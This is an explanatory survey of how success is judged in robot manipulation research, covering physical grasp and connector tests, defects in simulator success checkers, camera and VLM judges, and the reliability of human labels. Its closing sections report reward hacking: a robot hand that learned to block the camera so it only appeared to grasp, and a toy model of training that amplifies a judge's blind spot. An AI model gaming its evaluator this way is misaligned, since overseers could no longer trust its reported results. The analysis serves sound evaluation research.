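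The labels were good enough to train robots to grasp. Levine and colleagues' robots succeeded in 80 of 100 grasps after training, compared with 31 of 100 for random grasping. Kalashnikov and colleagues reached 96% success on objects not in the training data.

When Kalashnikov and colleagues checked 28 recorded failures of that policy, three turned out to be successes. They suspect that the image subtraction misses small objects. At 1.5 mm per pixel, for example, an 8 mm bead covers about 22 of the 327,680 pixels in an image the size of theirs. A slight change in lighting could affect more pixels than that, so a threshold high enough to ignore such changes would also miss the bead. The team reports checking only the failures, so the rate of false successes is unknown.

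A dropped object can also bounce out of the bin, which leaves the two photographs identical. Pinto and Gupta mention that dropped objects sometimes rolled off their robot's table. Their labels came from a force reading and didn't depend on where an object landed, but some grasps were labeled successful even though the object then slipped out. They don't report how often this happened. Even a low rate would matter, because only 8% of their 40,287 random grasps were labeled successful. If 2% of the failed grasps had been labeled successful, nearly a quarter of the success labels would have been wrong.

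The height of the lift also matters. In one of Kalashnikov and colleagues' recordings, the policy lifted a toy octopus by its legs and ended the attempt. The octopus slipped out as the arm rose further, so the drop test correctly recorded a failure. The team notes that ending the attempt at a greater height would have given the policy better feedback. Lifting is still used as a criterion. *SkillWeaver* (2026) requires an object to rise at least 15 cm while staying in contact with a fingertip.

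Dropping the object as a test suits data collection because it puts the object back for the next attempt, but a robot that has to deliver the object would then have to pick it up again.

### Shaking and pulling a held object

A slow lift only shows that the grip can carry the object's weight. When the arm accelerates upwards, the load grows:

load = mass × (*g* + acceleration)

Two fingers can hold a load of up to 2 × friction coefficient × each finger's squeezing force. If the coefficient is 0.4 and each finger squeezes with 5 N, the limit is 4 N. A 300 g bottle weighs 2.9 N, so it passes the lift test. But if the arm later accelerates upwards at 5 m/s², the load rises to 4.4 N and the bottle slips.

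Shaking can reveal this weakness while the bottle is still over the bin. Moving it 2 cm up and down from its middle position three times per second gives a peak acceleration of 7.1 m/s² and a load of 5.1 N. The shake should be only slightly stronger than the forces expected during transport, because grips that would have held will fail a violent shake. A grip that passes with an empty bottle can fail once the bottle is full.

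Murray's warehouse robot used a gentler motion, lifting and pulling an item without taking it out of the bin. A person first chose where the robot should grasp the item and how wide to open the gripper. After the robot grasped and moved the item, the person watched the images from this motion and decided whether the grasp would succeed. If the person expected success, the robot pulled the item out; otherwise, the person could choose another grasp.

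Murray and colleagues designed the motion to reveal as much as possible while remaining reversible. It is also the first part of removing the item, so the robot can continue after a good grasp. The motion can expose a second item caught in the gripper, which touch sensors may not detect because they register a firm grip either way.

The team's classifier, trained on people's labels, did far better after a two-second pull than with passive images, and even shorter pulls helped:

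| Length of the test | Accuracy, familiar objects | Accuracy, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 72% | 64% |
| 1.0 s | 81% | 75% |
| 1.5 s | 87% | 83% |
| 2.0 s | 94% | 90% |

When the robot used these verdicts to retry bad grasps, its success rate on familiar objects rose from 57% to 67%, but items picked per hour fell from 46 to 44. The gain in success could be partly chance, since each method had only ten trials of 12 picks, although success on new objects rose by a similar amount, from 49% to 58%. Using the verdicts as rewards for further training worked better, with 73% success and 58 items per hour on familiar objects.

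The test also made data collection faster. In one hour, the robot collected 158 labelled grasps with the test, compared with 82 when it removed every item completely. People had to intervene 6 times instead of 24, but 4% of the test's labels were wrong.

### Tugging on connectors

Factories have long had to deal with parts that look connected but aren't locked in place. Cirris' *Connector Contact Retention*, a guide from a maker of cable testers, describes metal contacts that haven't locked into their plastic housing but sit deep enough to pass both a visual inspection and an electrical test. These contacts can later slide back and break the connection. One of the guide's remedies is to train workers to push, listen for a click and then pull.

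*Terminal un-seated tester for smart kitting of wired connectors* (Cazares, 2021) is a patent for an assembly station that automates the check. The station holds the connector, measures the pull on it through each wire, and releases it only after every wire has passed.

Other checks don't require pulling on the connector. Molex's *Ergonomic Considerations Within Electronic Connector Design* (2023) describes housings that give an audible click and a noticeable change in feel when they lock. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), some connectors light an LED once they make electrical contact. A camera can easily detect the light, but as Cirris' example shows, electrical contact doesn't prove that a lock has engaged.

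A robot's tug has to be stronger than the friction holding an unlocked plug and weaker than the lock. If unlocked plugs come out at 5 to 10 N and locked ones can withstand 60 N, a 20 N pull distinguishes them with some margin on both sides. The robot also has to confirm that it reached 20 N. If its fingers slip off at 4 N, even an unlocked plug stays in place and passes the test.

Robots may not yet do much of this work in factories. *AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation* (2025) notes that people still fit connectors by hand when installing wire harnesses.

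### Robots that choose their own tests

People designed the tests in all these examples, but in *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022) had robots learn one. They supplied physical examples of success, such as locked doors, and took failures from a policy that had learned the task without any tests. A second policy then practised on both, earning a reward when a classifier could tell from the scene it left behind whether the example had been a success.

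The robot discovered sensible tests this way. It pulled on the door, poked the bottom block of a stack and tried to loosen a screw. The team then used the verdicts to reward the policy that did the task. In a final version, the robot also ran the test while doing the task and tried again after a failure, up to ten times.

| Task | Correct verdicts | Task success, trained without tests | Task success, trained with tests | Task success, also tested while working |
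|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking a door (simulated) | 99% | 3% | 64% | 96% |
| Stacking blocks with the heaviest at the bottom (simulated) | 85% | 31% | 85% | 88% |
| Tightening a screw (real robot) | 98% | 2% | 82% | 99% |

These accuracies may be higher than a camera-based judge would achieve, because the classifier received exact positions and angles instead of images. The experiment also used a valve as the screw, with a motor underneath that imitated tightening.

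Poking was the least accurate test and by far the most destructive. In about 10,000 training episodes that began with a good stack, the robot destroyed the stack roughly 7,000 times. In the screw task, the robot couldn't undo the tightened screw, so it could test the same one 100 times. For the door, the team added a separate fixed handle so that pulling wouldn't turn the latch. Huang and colleagues suggest penalising the test policy for destroying good examples.

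Recent robot agents based on VLMs mostly follow written instructions about what to check. *Real2Gym*'s check for a held object, for instance, uses only images and the gripper's state. *Contact Harness* (2026) comes closer to letting the model choose a test. Its VLM inserts connectors by trying small shifts and rotations, one at a time, and checking whether each one reduces the sideways force and twisting. But the prompt sets out this procedure, which tests corrections during the task rather than the final result.

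*RoboHarn-Evo* (2026) compares the scene before and after each action and can return "unverified" when the evidence is missing or contradictory. An agent could respond to that verdict by tugging or lifting the object, and so reserve physical tests for cases it can't judge from images.

### When a test is worth the risk

A test can turn a success into a failure, as when a poke topples a good stack, or a failure into a success. When a robot presses around the rim of a snap-on lid to see whether any part moves, the pressure may snap a loose edge shut. *Contact Harness* uses this effect deliberately. If a plug doesn't look fully inserted, the agent grips it again from behind and pushes.

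A test that finishes the task is useful when the only goal is a closed lid or a connected plug. But a laboratory measuring a policy's success rate should count a lid that moved during the press as a failure, because otherwise the policy gets credit for the judge's push. A good stack that falls during the test should still count as a success, even though someone has to rebuild it.

To decide whether to run a test, let *q* be the chance that the attempt failed, *c* the share of failures the test catches and *M* the cost of missing one. Let *d* be the share of good results the test spoils, *D* the cost of each spoiled result and *T* the time the test takes. If the robot would otherwise accept the result, and the test passes every good result it doesn't spoil, it is worth running when

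*q* × *c* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *d* × *D* + *T*

The left side is the expected saving and the right side is the expected loss. The table gives some made-up cases, measured in seconds of the robot's time. In each, 10% of attempts fail, the test takes two seconds and a spoiled result wastes a minute.

| Test | Failures caught | Cost of missing one | Good results spoiled | Expected saving | Expected cost |
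|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tug on a plug that will soon be behind a panel | 95% | 3,600 s | 0.1% | 342 s | 2.1 s |
| Firm poke at a stack | 85% | 60 s | 20% | 5.1 s | 12.8 s |
| Gentle poke at a stack | 60% | 60 s | 2% | 3.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Firm poke at a stack whose later fall would stop work for an hour | 85% | 3,600 s | 20% | 306 s | 12.8 s |

The gentle poke misses more bad stacks than the firm one, but it is the better choice when a later fall wastes only a minute. For fragile or expensive goods, *D* should include the damage as well as the time, and this can make even a test that rarely spoils anything not worth doing.

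Wan and colleagues found that cheaper and quicker verdicts on robot attempts tend to be less credible. A laboratory can use a camera to judge every attempt and physical tests to check a random sample. Testing 200 of 10,000 attempts, for example, could supply the more reliable labels needed to correct the success rate measured by the camera.

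## Success checks in simulators compared with checks by camera

A simulator's success checker can determine whether a plug is fully inserted without a tug test, because it reads the stored positions and contacts directly. The gripper can't hide this data, and the checker doesn't have to estimate depth. Researchers therefore often treat its results as correct and score other judges against them.

But a checker tests only the conditions its author wrote. Song and colleagues give an example from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The robot has to place an object, such as a computer mouse, on a stand. In words, the rule is:

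```
success if
    the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally
    and the last command to the left gripper was "open"
    and the last command to the right gripper was "open"
```

The rule has no condition for height or contact. Song and colleagues had the simulated robot pick up a mouse, carry it over the stand and lift it, then sent the command to open the fingers. The fingers take time to open, so one simulation step later they were still closed around the mouse, 21 cm above the stand. All three of the rule's conditions were met, so the benchmark recorded a success and ended the attempt. An ordinary camera at the side would have shown the mouse in the air.

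RoboTwin tests its checkers with a scripted expert, a program that performs each task in the intended way. The benchmark uses a starting scene only if the expert passes the check in it. This shows that the checker accepts one correct way of doing the task, but not that it rejects wrong ways or accepts other correct ones.

### How SimAudit looks for errors

Song and colleagues built SimAudit, an automated audit with four stages:

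1. Read: a language model receives the instruction and the checker's code. It writes down what the instruction requires, then separately what the code accepts, so that the code doesn't influence how it interprets the task.
2. Guess: the model proposes up to four situations in which the checker and a person would disagree. For each, it predicts the checker's verdict and names the line of code responsible.
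3. Stage: the model writes a short program that creates the situation in the unmodified simulator, with the robot's own motions where possible, and records the verdict.
4. Review: if the verdict matches the prediction, SimAudit repeats the situation and takes pictures from several cameras. A separate reviewer, a VLM, gets the instruction, the pictures and the verdict, but not the code, and decides whether the verdict is wrong.

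A situation counts only if a robot could bring it about, so a mouse that hangs in the air because the program put it there does not count.

The audit covered 142 tasks in three benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365, which has kitchen tasks, and RoboDojo, which has both simulated and real-robot tasks. The model proposed 568 situations, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183. After the review and removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained in 49 tasks, 40 of them false successes and 21 false failures.

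Two people examined all 61 defects and agreed that the verdict was wrong in each case. They also checked 50 randomly chosen cases that the reviewer had rejected and found no real defects. The 61 defects are therefore well supported, but there may be more, since the model made at most four guesses per task. The audit cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes per task on average.

### What the checkers got wrong

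| Cause | Example | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | The robot lifts a bottle but never shakes it | 10 | 7 | 0 | False success |
| Unstated requirement | Two bottles must end up at the table's centre | 5 | 1 | 9 | False failure |
| Indirect signal | The rule reads the gripper's command, not its position | 15 | 0 | 1 | 10 false successes, 6 false failures |
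| Loose geometry | A straw across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 0 | 8 | 2 | False success |
| Verdict too early | A stack passes just before it topples | 1 | 2 | 0 | False success |

Defects in simulator success checks can make success rates too high or too low. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects are false successes. Many come from shared rules that test only contact and horizontal distance, so fruit lying beside an overturned colander counts as being in it. In RoboDojo, 9 of the 12 defects are false failures. For example, one checker rejects a digit 8 after a half turn, although it looks the same either way up.

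Success checks that read the gripper's command produce both false successes and false failures. RoboTwin, for example, counts the gripper as open only when the command is above 0.8. If a robot puts a cup on its coaster, opens its gripper to 0.7 and moves away, the checker keeps returning failure.

In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the benchmark recorded a success while the object was still in the gripper. When Song and colleagues let those simulations continue with the gripper still commanded to open, all ten objects ended up in the right place. Some of these false successes may therefore be real ones that were recorded too early. But the benchmark would also record a success if a policy stopped while holding the object in the air.

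### Re-scoring the policies

Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers. The new versions test whether the fingers exert force on the object, add the missing conditions, drop the unstated ones and require success to last for one second. The new versions still accepted 1,233 attempts by the scripted experts, so the repairs had not made the tasks harder than intended. The team also used both the old and new checkers to score the same attempts by trained policies, and the table shows some of the results.

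| Benchmark | Policy | Success rate, original checker | Success rate, repaired checker | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.1% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5% | 40.0% | 4.5% |
| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9.1% |

VPP's 9.1%, or ten of 110 attempts, was the largest change for any policy. For RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, the team ran only tasks with a known defect, so the changes across those whole benchmarks would be smaller.

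The repairs didn't change the policy ranking on any of the three benchmarks. They came close on RoboDojo, where Rex-M1's lead over VPP shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, a difference of one attempt.

Success rates on individual tasks changed far more than the averages. In "click bell", the simulator can report contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm, and the original checker accepts it. With the repaired checker, the success rate of a policy called X-VLA falls from 95% to 20% and that of π0.5 falls to zero, while LingBot-VA keeps all its successes. Presses that never touched their target account for 92 of the 205 verdicts that changed on RoboTwin. By contrast, the original checker was too strict in a task where the robot puts a stapler on a pad. It gave Evo-1 no successes, although most of the policy's attempts had worked, because the stapler was a few degrees off an angle that the instruction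 doesn't mention.

Errors like these also distort the scores of camera judges. Suppose a perfect camera judge assessed 100 of X-VLA's bell attempts, and someone scored the judge against the original checker's verdicts. The judge would pass 20 attempts and the checker would pass 95, so they would disagree on at least 75. If the checker's 95 passes included all 20 real successes, the perfect judge's balanced accuracy would be only 0.61.

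### Other errors in simulated results

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, audited seven benchmarks by hand. They were suspicious because policies sped up by approximating their calculations sometimes scored higher than the original policies. The team plotted the paths of objects against the region that the checker accepts, and watched the video where a plot looked odd. They found 22 bugs and four design limitations.

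In one task, the robot has to pick up a bottle and drop it into a dustbin. A faster version of the policy knocked the bottle off the table, and the checker counted a success because the bottle rolled into the accepted region. An added rule then required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle falls. This lowered the faster version's success rate from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's stayed at 24%. In another benchmark, the instruction was to turn a stove on, but the checker required it to be off.

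Unlike Song's repairs, these bug fixes sometimes changed the ranking, probably because the team compared versions of one policy that scored almost the same. In the most extreme case, the fixes raised the original policy from 0.4% to 53.2% and from last place to first. All four versions were within about one point of each other before and after the fixes, so the new order means little, and the 53-point error in the score is much more serious.

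Exact positions also don't remove the need to choose a threshold. In a task where the robot has to scan an object, the original policy succeeded 31% of the time and a faster version 36% when the rule allowed a sideways error of 25 mm. When the rule allowed 50 mm, the original succeeded 58% of the time and the faster version 50%.

Even a correct rule can give a misleading verdict if the simulated physics is wrong. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt in which LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. The simulator calculated that the can overlapped the basket's wall and separated them in a single step, which launched the can at 22 m/s. The checker correctly found that the can wasn't in the basket, even though the policy had put it there. In the cases the team traced, the parts that supposedly overlapped were typically 15 mm apart.

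Such launches occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers. Not all 40 attempts would otherwise have succeeded. When the team replayed the recorded actions with a limit on how fast the simulator could push objects apart, the success rate on these tasks rose only from 83.1% to 87.3%. The launch can't be diagnosed from video alone because it takes 4 milliseconds and falls between two frames, but it is visible in the can's recorded speed and contacts.

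### Why SimAudit can rely on pictures

Pictures can help correct a simulator's success rule, even though the rule has exact data, because they show whether the scene satisfies the instruction. Coordinates alone aren't enough to determine this, since someone first has to decide which coordinates count as "on the stand".

SimAudit's reviewer also works under much better conditions than a judge in a laboratory. Simulated cameras take up no space, so SimAudit can aim several at the object from different sides. It takes pictures at the first moment of success, after a short wait and at the end, and it can repeat the scene. The reviewer has a specific claim to check, such as "the mouse is still in the gripper", and can answer that the pictures don't show it. An unclear picture therefore usually leads to a missed defect rather than a false report of one. The audit probably misses defects that are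 hard to see, such as a rule that accepts a peg 1 mm short of its seat.

On RoboTwin, 91 situations produced the predicted verdict, but the reviewer rejected 59 of them. The reviewer rejected 37 because no robot could have brought them about, 19 because the pictures contradicted the claim or showed a reasonable success, and three because the pictures didn't show the claimed situation.

### Scoring real robots with trained classifiers

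Wan and colleagues note that rules for judging success by an object's final position are still limited to simulation, because on a real table a camera system can only estimate that position.

In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) replaced the rule with an image classifier trained for each scene. Their robot arm works under a fixed camera and constant lighting on five tasks: opening a drawer, closing it, moving a toy eggplant to a sink or a basket, and folding a cloth. For each scene, they labelled about 1,000 images and trained PaliGemma, a small VLM, to answer one question, such as "Is the drawer open?" They used a classifier only if its accuracy was above 95%. Otherwise, they added images it had misjudged and retrained it.

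After each attempt, the classifier judges the final image and another policy resets the scene. In one test, the system ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours and needed human help three times. Setting up a new task takes a person one to three hours.

The team compared AutoEval with evaluations run by people, using six policies and 50 attempts per policy and task. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.942, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. To measure ranking errors, the team took the largest gap in success rate between each policy and any other that AutoEval ranked in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there was none. The average was 0.015, so AutoEval rarely reversed the order of two policies whose success rates differed much.

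A high correlation can hide a bias, because a system that doubled every success rate would still score 1. Adding up the published counts gives a more direct comparison:

| Task (300 attempts each) | Successes according to AutoEval | Successes according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 104 | 98 |
| Close the drawer | 165 | 153 |
| Eggplant to basket | 46 | 46 |
| Eggplant to sink | 47 | 47 |
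| Fold the cloth | 46 | 35 |

AutoEval's success counts were close to people's overall but slightly higher. The largest disagreement was on the cloth-folding task, where AutoEval counted 12 successes in 50 attempts by one policy and people counted three. People required a fold at least a quarter of the way along the diagonal, while the classifier was asked only whether the cloth was folded, so they may have applied different standards. Some of the gap could also be chance. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that this comparison tests the whole system, not the classifier alone.

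The AutoEval team checked 50 eggplant attempts individually and found three false successes, all linked to a failed reset. If the eggplant is still in the sink from the previous attempt, the final image shows a success whatever the policy does. Judging the first image as well would catch this error.

AutoEval's verdicts reflected the real robot's performance more accurately than a simulation of the same scenes did. The Open π0 policy put the eggplant in the sink in 47 of 50 real attempts but only 6 of 50 simulated ones. On the basket task, it succeeded in 7 real attempts and 45 simulated ones. Even if a checker judges every simulated attempt correctly, the simulated success rate can be far from the real one.

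### Tags, motion capture and instrumented fixtures

Extra equipment can recover some of the facts that a simulator would store:

| Equipment | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Printed tag on the object | Position and rotation, from one camera | Everything while the gripper covers the tag |
| Motion capture, in which several cameras track reflective markers | Position and rotation, often to within a millimetre | Contact, and any markers that the hand covers |
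| Scale under a bowl | Added weight | Which object is in the bowl, or whether the gripper is pressing on it |
| Switch or circuit in a fixture | One event, such as a plug touching its contacts | Everything else |

Tags and markers suit rigid objects such as boxes and trays. They don't work on water, and a few markers on a towel won't show its inner folds. An error in a tag's estimated rotation also causes position errors that grow with distance from the tag. If the rotation is off by one degree, the estimated position of a point 10 cm away is off by 1.7 mm, almost enough to make a peg that stopped 2 mm short look fully inserted.

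An instrumented fixture can check success without a camera. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (2026) describes a robot competition that used an electronic task board. Referees placed the board at random on a table, and each robot had ten minutes to find it and complete a series of steps that included inserting, levering, wrapping and pressing. The board's circuits tracked the completed steps, for which teams received points. This method works even when the gripper hides the plug from view. But someone has to design a sensor for each step, and the circuit, like a simulator's success checker, registers only what its designer chose to measure.

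### Can a judge chosen in simulation be trusted on real video?

Simulation is convenient for testing camera judges because the checker labels every attempt automatically. FailBench provides some evidence that the results also apply to real recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues' 13 judges ranked in nearly the same order on simulated and real recordings, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The simulated recordings were only 1.3 points easier on average.

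The team also found that scores varied more on real data, with a variance of 0.0135 compared with 0.0089 in simulation. They warn that simulation may hide differences between judges, so a judge chosen there may do worse on a real robot. The variances alone are weak evidence for this, because the judges' average scores span almost the same range in both settings, from 0.50 to 0.76 on real data and from 0.51 to 0.77 in simulation. The higher variance on real data may partly reflect differences among the 11 real datasets scored, compared with only two simulated ones.

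The scores of individual judges support the warning better. Qwen3-VL-8B was two points behind Gemini 3 Flash in simulation (0.75 against 0.77) but eight points behind on real data (0.68 against 0.76). It was the best of all 13 judges on SimplerEnv, one of the two simulated datasets, so a laboratory that tested only on that dataset would have chosen it. The high rank correlation comes largely from the wide gap between strong and weak judges, so it is little help in identifying the best of the strong ones.

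A simulated test can still expose a poor judge. *VISOR* tested two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,032 simulated videos, half of them failures. Its precision and recall figures imply the following rates:

| Task | Successes passed, GPT-4.1 | Failures passed, GPT-4.1 | Successes passed, Gemini | Failures passed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 54% | 16% | 84% | 54% |
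| Move one object near another | 25% | 5% | 73% | 57% |
| Put an object in another | 74% | 2% | 65% | 18% |
| Put an object on another | 75% | 3% | 87% | 42% |

Although simulated images have no sensor noise, Gemini judged more than half of the failed attempts successful on two tasks, and GPT-4.1 judged three quarters of the successful attempts failures on one. Both models assigned their answers average probabilities of about 98% or higher, so a laboratory couldn't have used those probabilities to find the errors. *VISOR* predicts that noise and motion blur will make real recordings even harder to judge.

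A judge's accuracy can depend on the source of the images even when the task stays the same. Wan and colleagues cite *GE-Sim 2.0*, which tested one judge on real video and on model-generated video of the same tasks. The judge's accuracy differed by eight points, which *GE-Sim 2.0* attributes to flaws in the generated images.

A laboratory can therefore use simulation to rule out weak judges, but it needs many labelled recordings from its own robot and cameras to choose among the strong ones. With 100 recordings and an accuracy of around 80%, the margin of error is about eight points, which is as large as the gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B on real data.

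## Human labels from recorded video and robots trained on them

Laboratories usually get their labels from people, and the quality of a label depends on what the person could see. Someone labeling from a recording has only the camera's view and can't lean over to look into the bowl, as a person standing beside the robot could. They can therefore mistake a carrot behind the bowl for one inside it as easily as a model can.

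### Labelling beside the robot or from a recording

*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) compares seven policies on twelve tabletop tasks. An operator in the room resets the scene and grades each attempt as "successful" if the robot achieved the goal cleanly, "suboptimal" if it achieved the goal with a poor finish, and a "failure" otherwise. Operators graded only 89 of 2,518 attempts suboptimal, but even these few can affect a close ranking. The policy ACT is one attempt ahead of MolmoAct 2 if only clean successes count, and two attempts behind if suboptimal ones count too.

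Labels made on the spot can still be wrong. In *Rollout then Recycle*, each operator watched three robots at once and spent about ten seconds per attempt on resetting and scoring, so a brief slip could go unnoticed. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released the recordings and note that each label is one operator's judgment.

They also warn that the editing reveals the label. Recordings of successes end at the moment of completion, while recordings of failures continue until the operator stops the robot, so a model trained on them could learn that long recordings are failures. RoboJev was trained on 1,388 of these attempts. It receives ten evenly spaced frames from each recording, which hide the recording's length but not the idle motion at the end. That motion may have contributed to its score of 0.95 on the same kind of robot, but probably only slightly, because general models without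 RoboJev's training scored almost as well.

In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities compare policies in pairs. An evaluator sets up a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies in turn from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then scores each attempt's progress from 0 to 100, picks the better attempt and explains the choice. Hiding the policies' names prevents favouritism, and an evaluator next to the robot can look at the scene from any side.

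The ranking from 612 such comparisons matched the ranking from an exhaustive test more closely than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did. But the same evaluators gave the progress scores used in the exhaustive test, so any scoring habit they shared would affect both rankings.

RoboArena evaluators' preferences reflect more than task success. They regularly gave two attempts the same progress score but preferred the one in which the robot moved more swiftly or confidently. The progress score also records the furthest point the robot reached, so a robot that put the carrot in the bowl and then tipped the bowl over could still get 100. Atreya and colleagues and the later *RoboColosseum* (2026) both point out that it is hard to use RoboArena to study one factor at a time, such as the camera angle, because evaluators choose their own tasks.

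The labels for RoboJev's test on community videos came from recordings alone, and 65 of the 200 clips were excluded as too unclear. RoboJev's accuracy on the other 135 was 93%. If it got half of the unclear clips right by chance, its accuracy over all 200 would be 79%. Chen didn't measure whether a second person would have given the same labels or found the same clips unclear.

Every attempt in ArmnetBench has an on-site grade and images from three cameras, so someone who hadn't seen the grades could label the recordings, and the two sets of labels could be compared directly. Model results already give a rough idea of what this comparison would show. GPT-6 Astra achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.93 against the operators' labels on the SO-101 arm, so the images seem to contain enough evidence to reach the operator's verdict for most of these attempts.

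### How often labellers agree

If nearly every attempt succeeds, two people who label at random will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 clips and each calls 80 of them successes. They agree on 90 clips, 75 successes and 15 failures. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, both would have said "success" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the clips and "failure" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is then

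(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. In the example, the two people's agreement about failures is much lower than 90%. Of the 20 clips that one person calls failures, the other calls only 15 failures.

People agree less when they judge long recordings. For *RoboGaze* (2026), people marked failures in 914 clips from models that generate robot video, in two separate passes per clip. Agreement on whether a clip contained a failure, measured by kappa, was 0.74 overall, 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for those longer than 80 seconds.

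Other studies measured agreement about quality rather than success. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded 908 successful attempts as high, medium or low quality, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored recordings from 1 to 10, and the reliability of a single expert's score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. These experts already knew whether each attempt had succeeded, so the result doesn't show how often they would have disagreed about success.

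Labellers can agree and still be wrong, since a misleading image can fool them all in the same way. Wan and colleagues note that studies judge models against human labels but seldom report how often those labels are wrong.

### Making labels more reliable

A rubric works best if people write it before they see the outcome. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, found that a model given only the instruction tends to add requirements of its own. For example, it may insist that a cabinet door be closed even though the door was open at the start. Their judge, PROVE, therefore works in two stages:

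1. It writes the conditions for success from the instruction, pictures of the starting scene and the target object, and a generated picture of the goal.
2. It sets the generated picture aside and checks each condition against 18 images from the end of the attempt, taken by three cameras.

PROVE's verdicts matched human labels for 96.8% of 6,500 simulated kitchen attempts, compared with 86.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol, which received the instruction and the final images. A person can also decide, for instance, whether a carrot resting on the rim counts before looking at where the carrot ended up. If the people who supplied the labels also judged from camera images, a match doesn't show that either the label or the verdict was right about something the cameras missed.

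Having two people label each clip catches slips of attention. If each person independently slips in 5% of clips, both slip in only 0.25%, and a third person can settle the disagreements. Double labeling doesn't help when the video itself misleads both people.

Letting labelers mark a clip "unclear" keeps guesses out of the labels. The laboratory can then look for other evidence about those clips, such as a second camera's recording or the operator's notes. It should report how many clips remain unclear.

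Automatic labels need the same care. For much of RoboJev's community training data, Chen kept a clip only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were both at least 90% confident in the same verdict. If Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged the clip, its verdict had to match. This filter removes clips the models are unsure about, but Chen acknowledges that errors shared by the models may remain.

### The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

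A wrong label used as a reward can change what a robot does, while one in a test set only distorts a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without a hand-written reward. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better clip from each. A reward model learned to predict those choices, and the policy then trained on its scores.

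The method needed little human time because people judged less than 1% of what the policy did. About 900 choices, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. But the policy learned from a model of what looked good to people who saw only the clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. These attempts looked good to the people choosing between clips. To learn this, the policy only had to produce the pose by accident a few times and get a high score for it, without any notion of deceiving people.

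The team added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge and solved the problem in that task. The lines supplied evidence missing from the original image, which more clips or more careful viewers could not have provided. OpenAI describes a single case and doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred.

### Why training enlarges a blind spot

Current models make similar mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe an attempt that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt full marks for placing the toy. If that score is the reward in training, letting go of the toy would not increase it.

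Suppose a policy puts the carrot in the bowl in 20 of 100 attempts, ends with the carrot held above the bowl in 10, and fails obviously in the other 70. The judge passes the first two outcomes and rejects the third, and each round of training doubles the weight of each outcome the judge passes. After one round the weights are 40, 20 and 70, so the three outcomes make up 31%, 15% and 54% of attempts.

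In the last two columns of the table, the held carrot looks slightly more convincing than a carrot in the bowl, so its weight grows 2.5 times per round instead of doubling.

| Rounds of training | Real successes | False successes | Judge's balanced accuracy | Real successes, held carrot scores higher | False successes, held carrot scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 0.94 | 20% | 10% |
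| 1 | 31% | 15% | 0.89 | 30% | 19% |
| 3 | 52% | 26% | 0.73 | 41% | 40% |
| 5 | 62% | 31% | 0.59 | 38% | 58% |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 0.50 | 18% | 82% |

When both outcomes score the same, the success rate triples, which looks like progress, but the share of false successes triples too. The judge's balanced accuracy drops to chance, even though the judge hasn't changed, because training removes the obvious failures it could recognise and leaves the ones it can't. When the held carrot scores higher, the success rate first rises and then collapses.

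Before training, only 10% of attempts fell into the blind spot, so an ordinary test would have rated this judge as very good.

### What a judge with a partial view rewards

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically. In their model, a judge estimates each attempt's expected value from what they can see and what they believe about the rest, and usually prefers whichever of two attempts has the higher expected value. Training then treats these preferences as if the judge had seen everything.

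For any policy, the judge's errors add up as follows:

apparent performance = true performance + average overestimate − average underestimate

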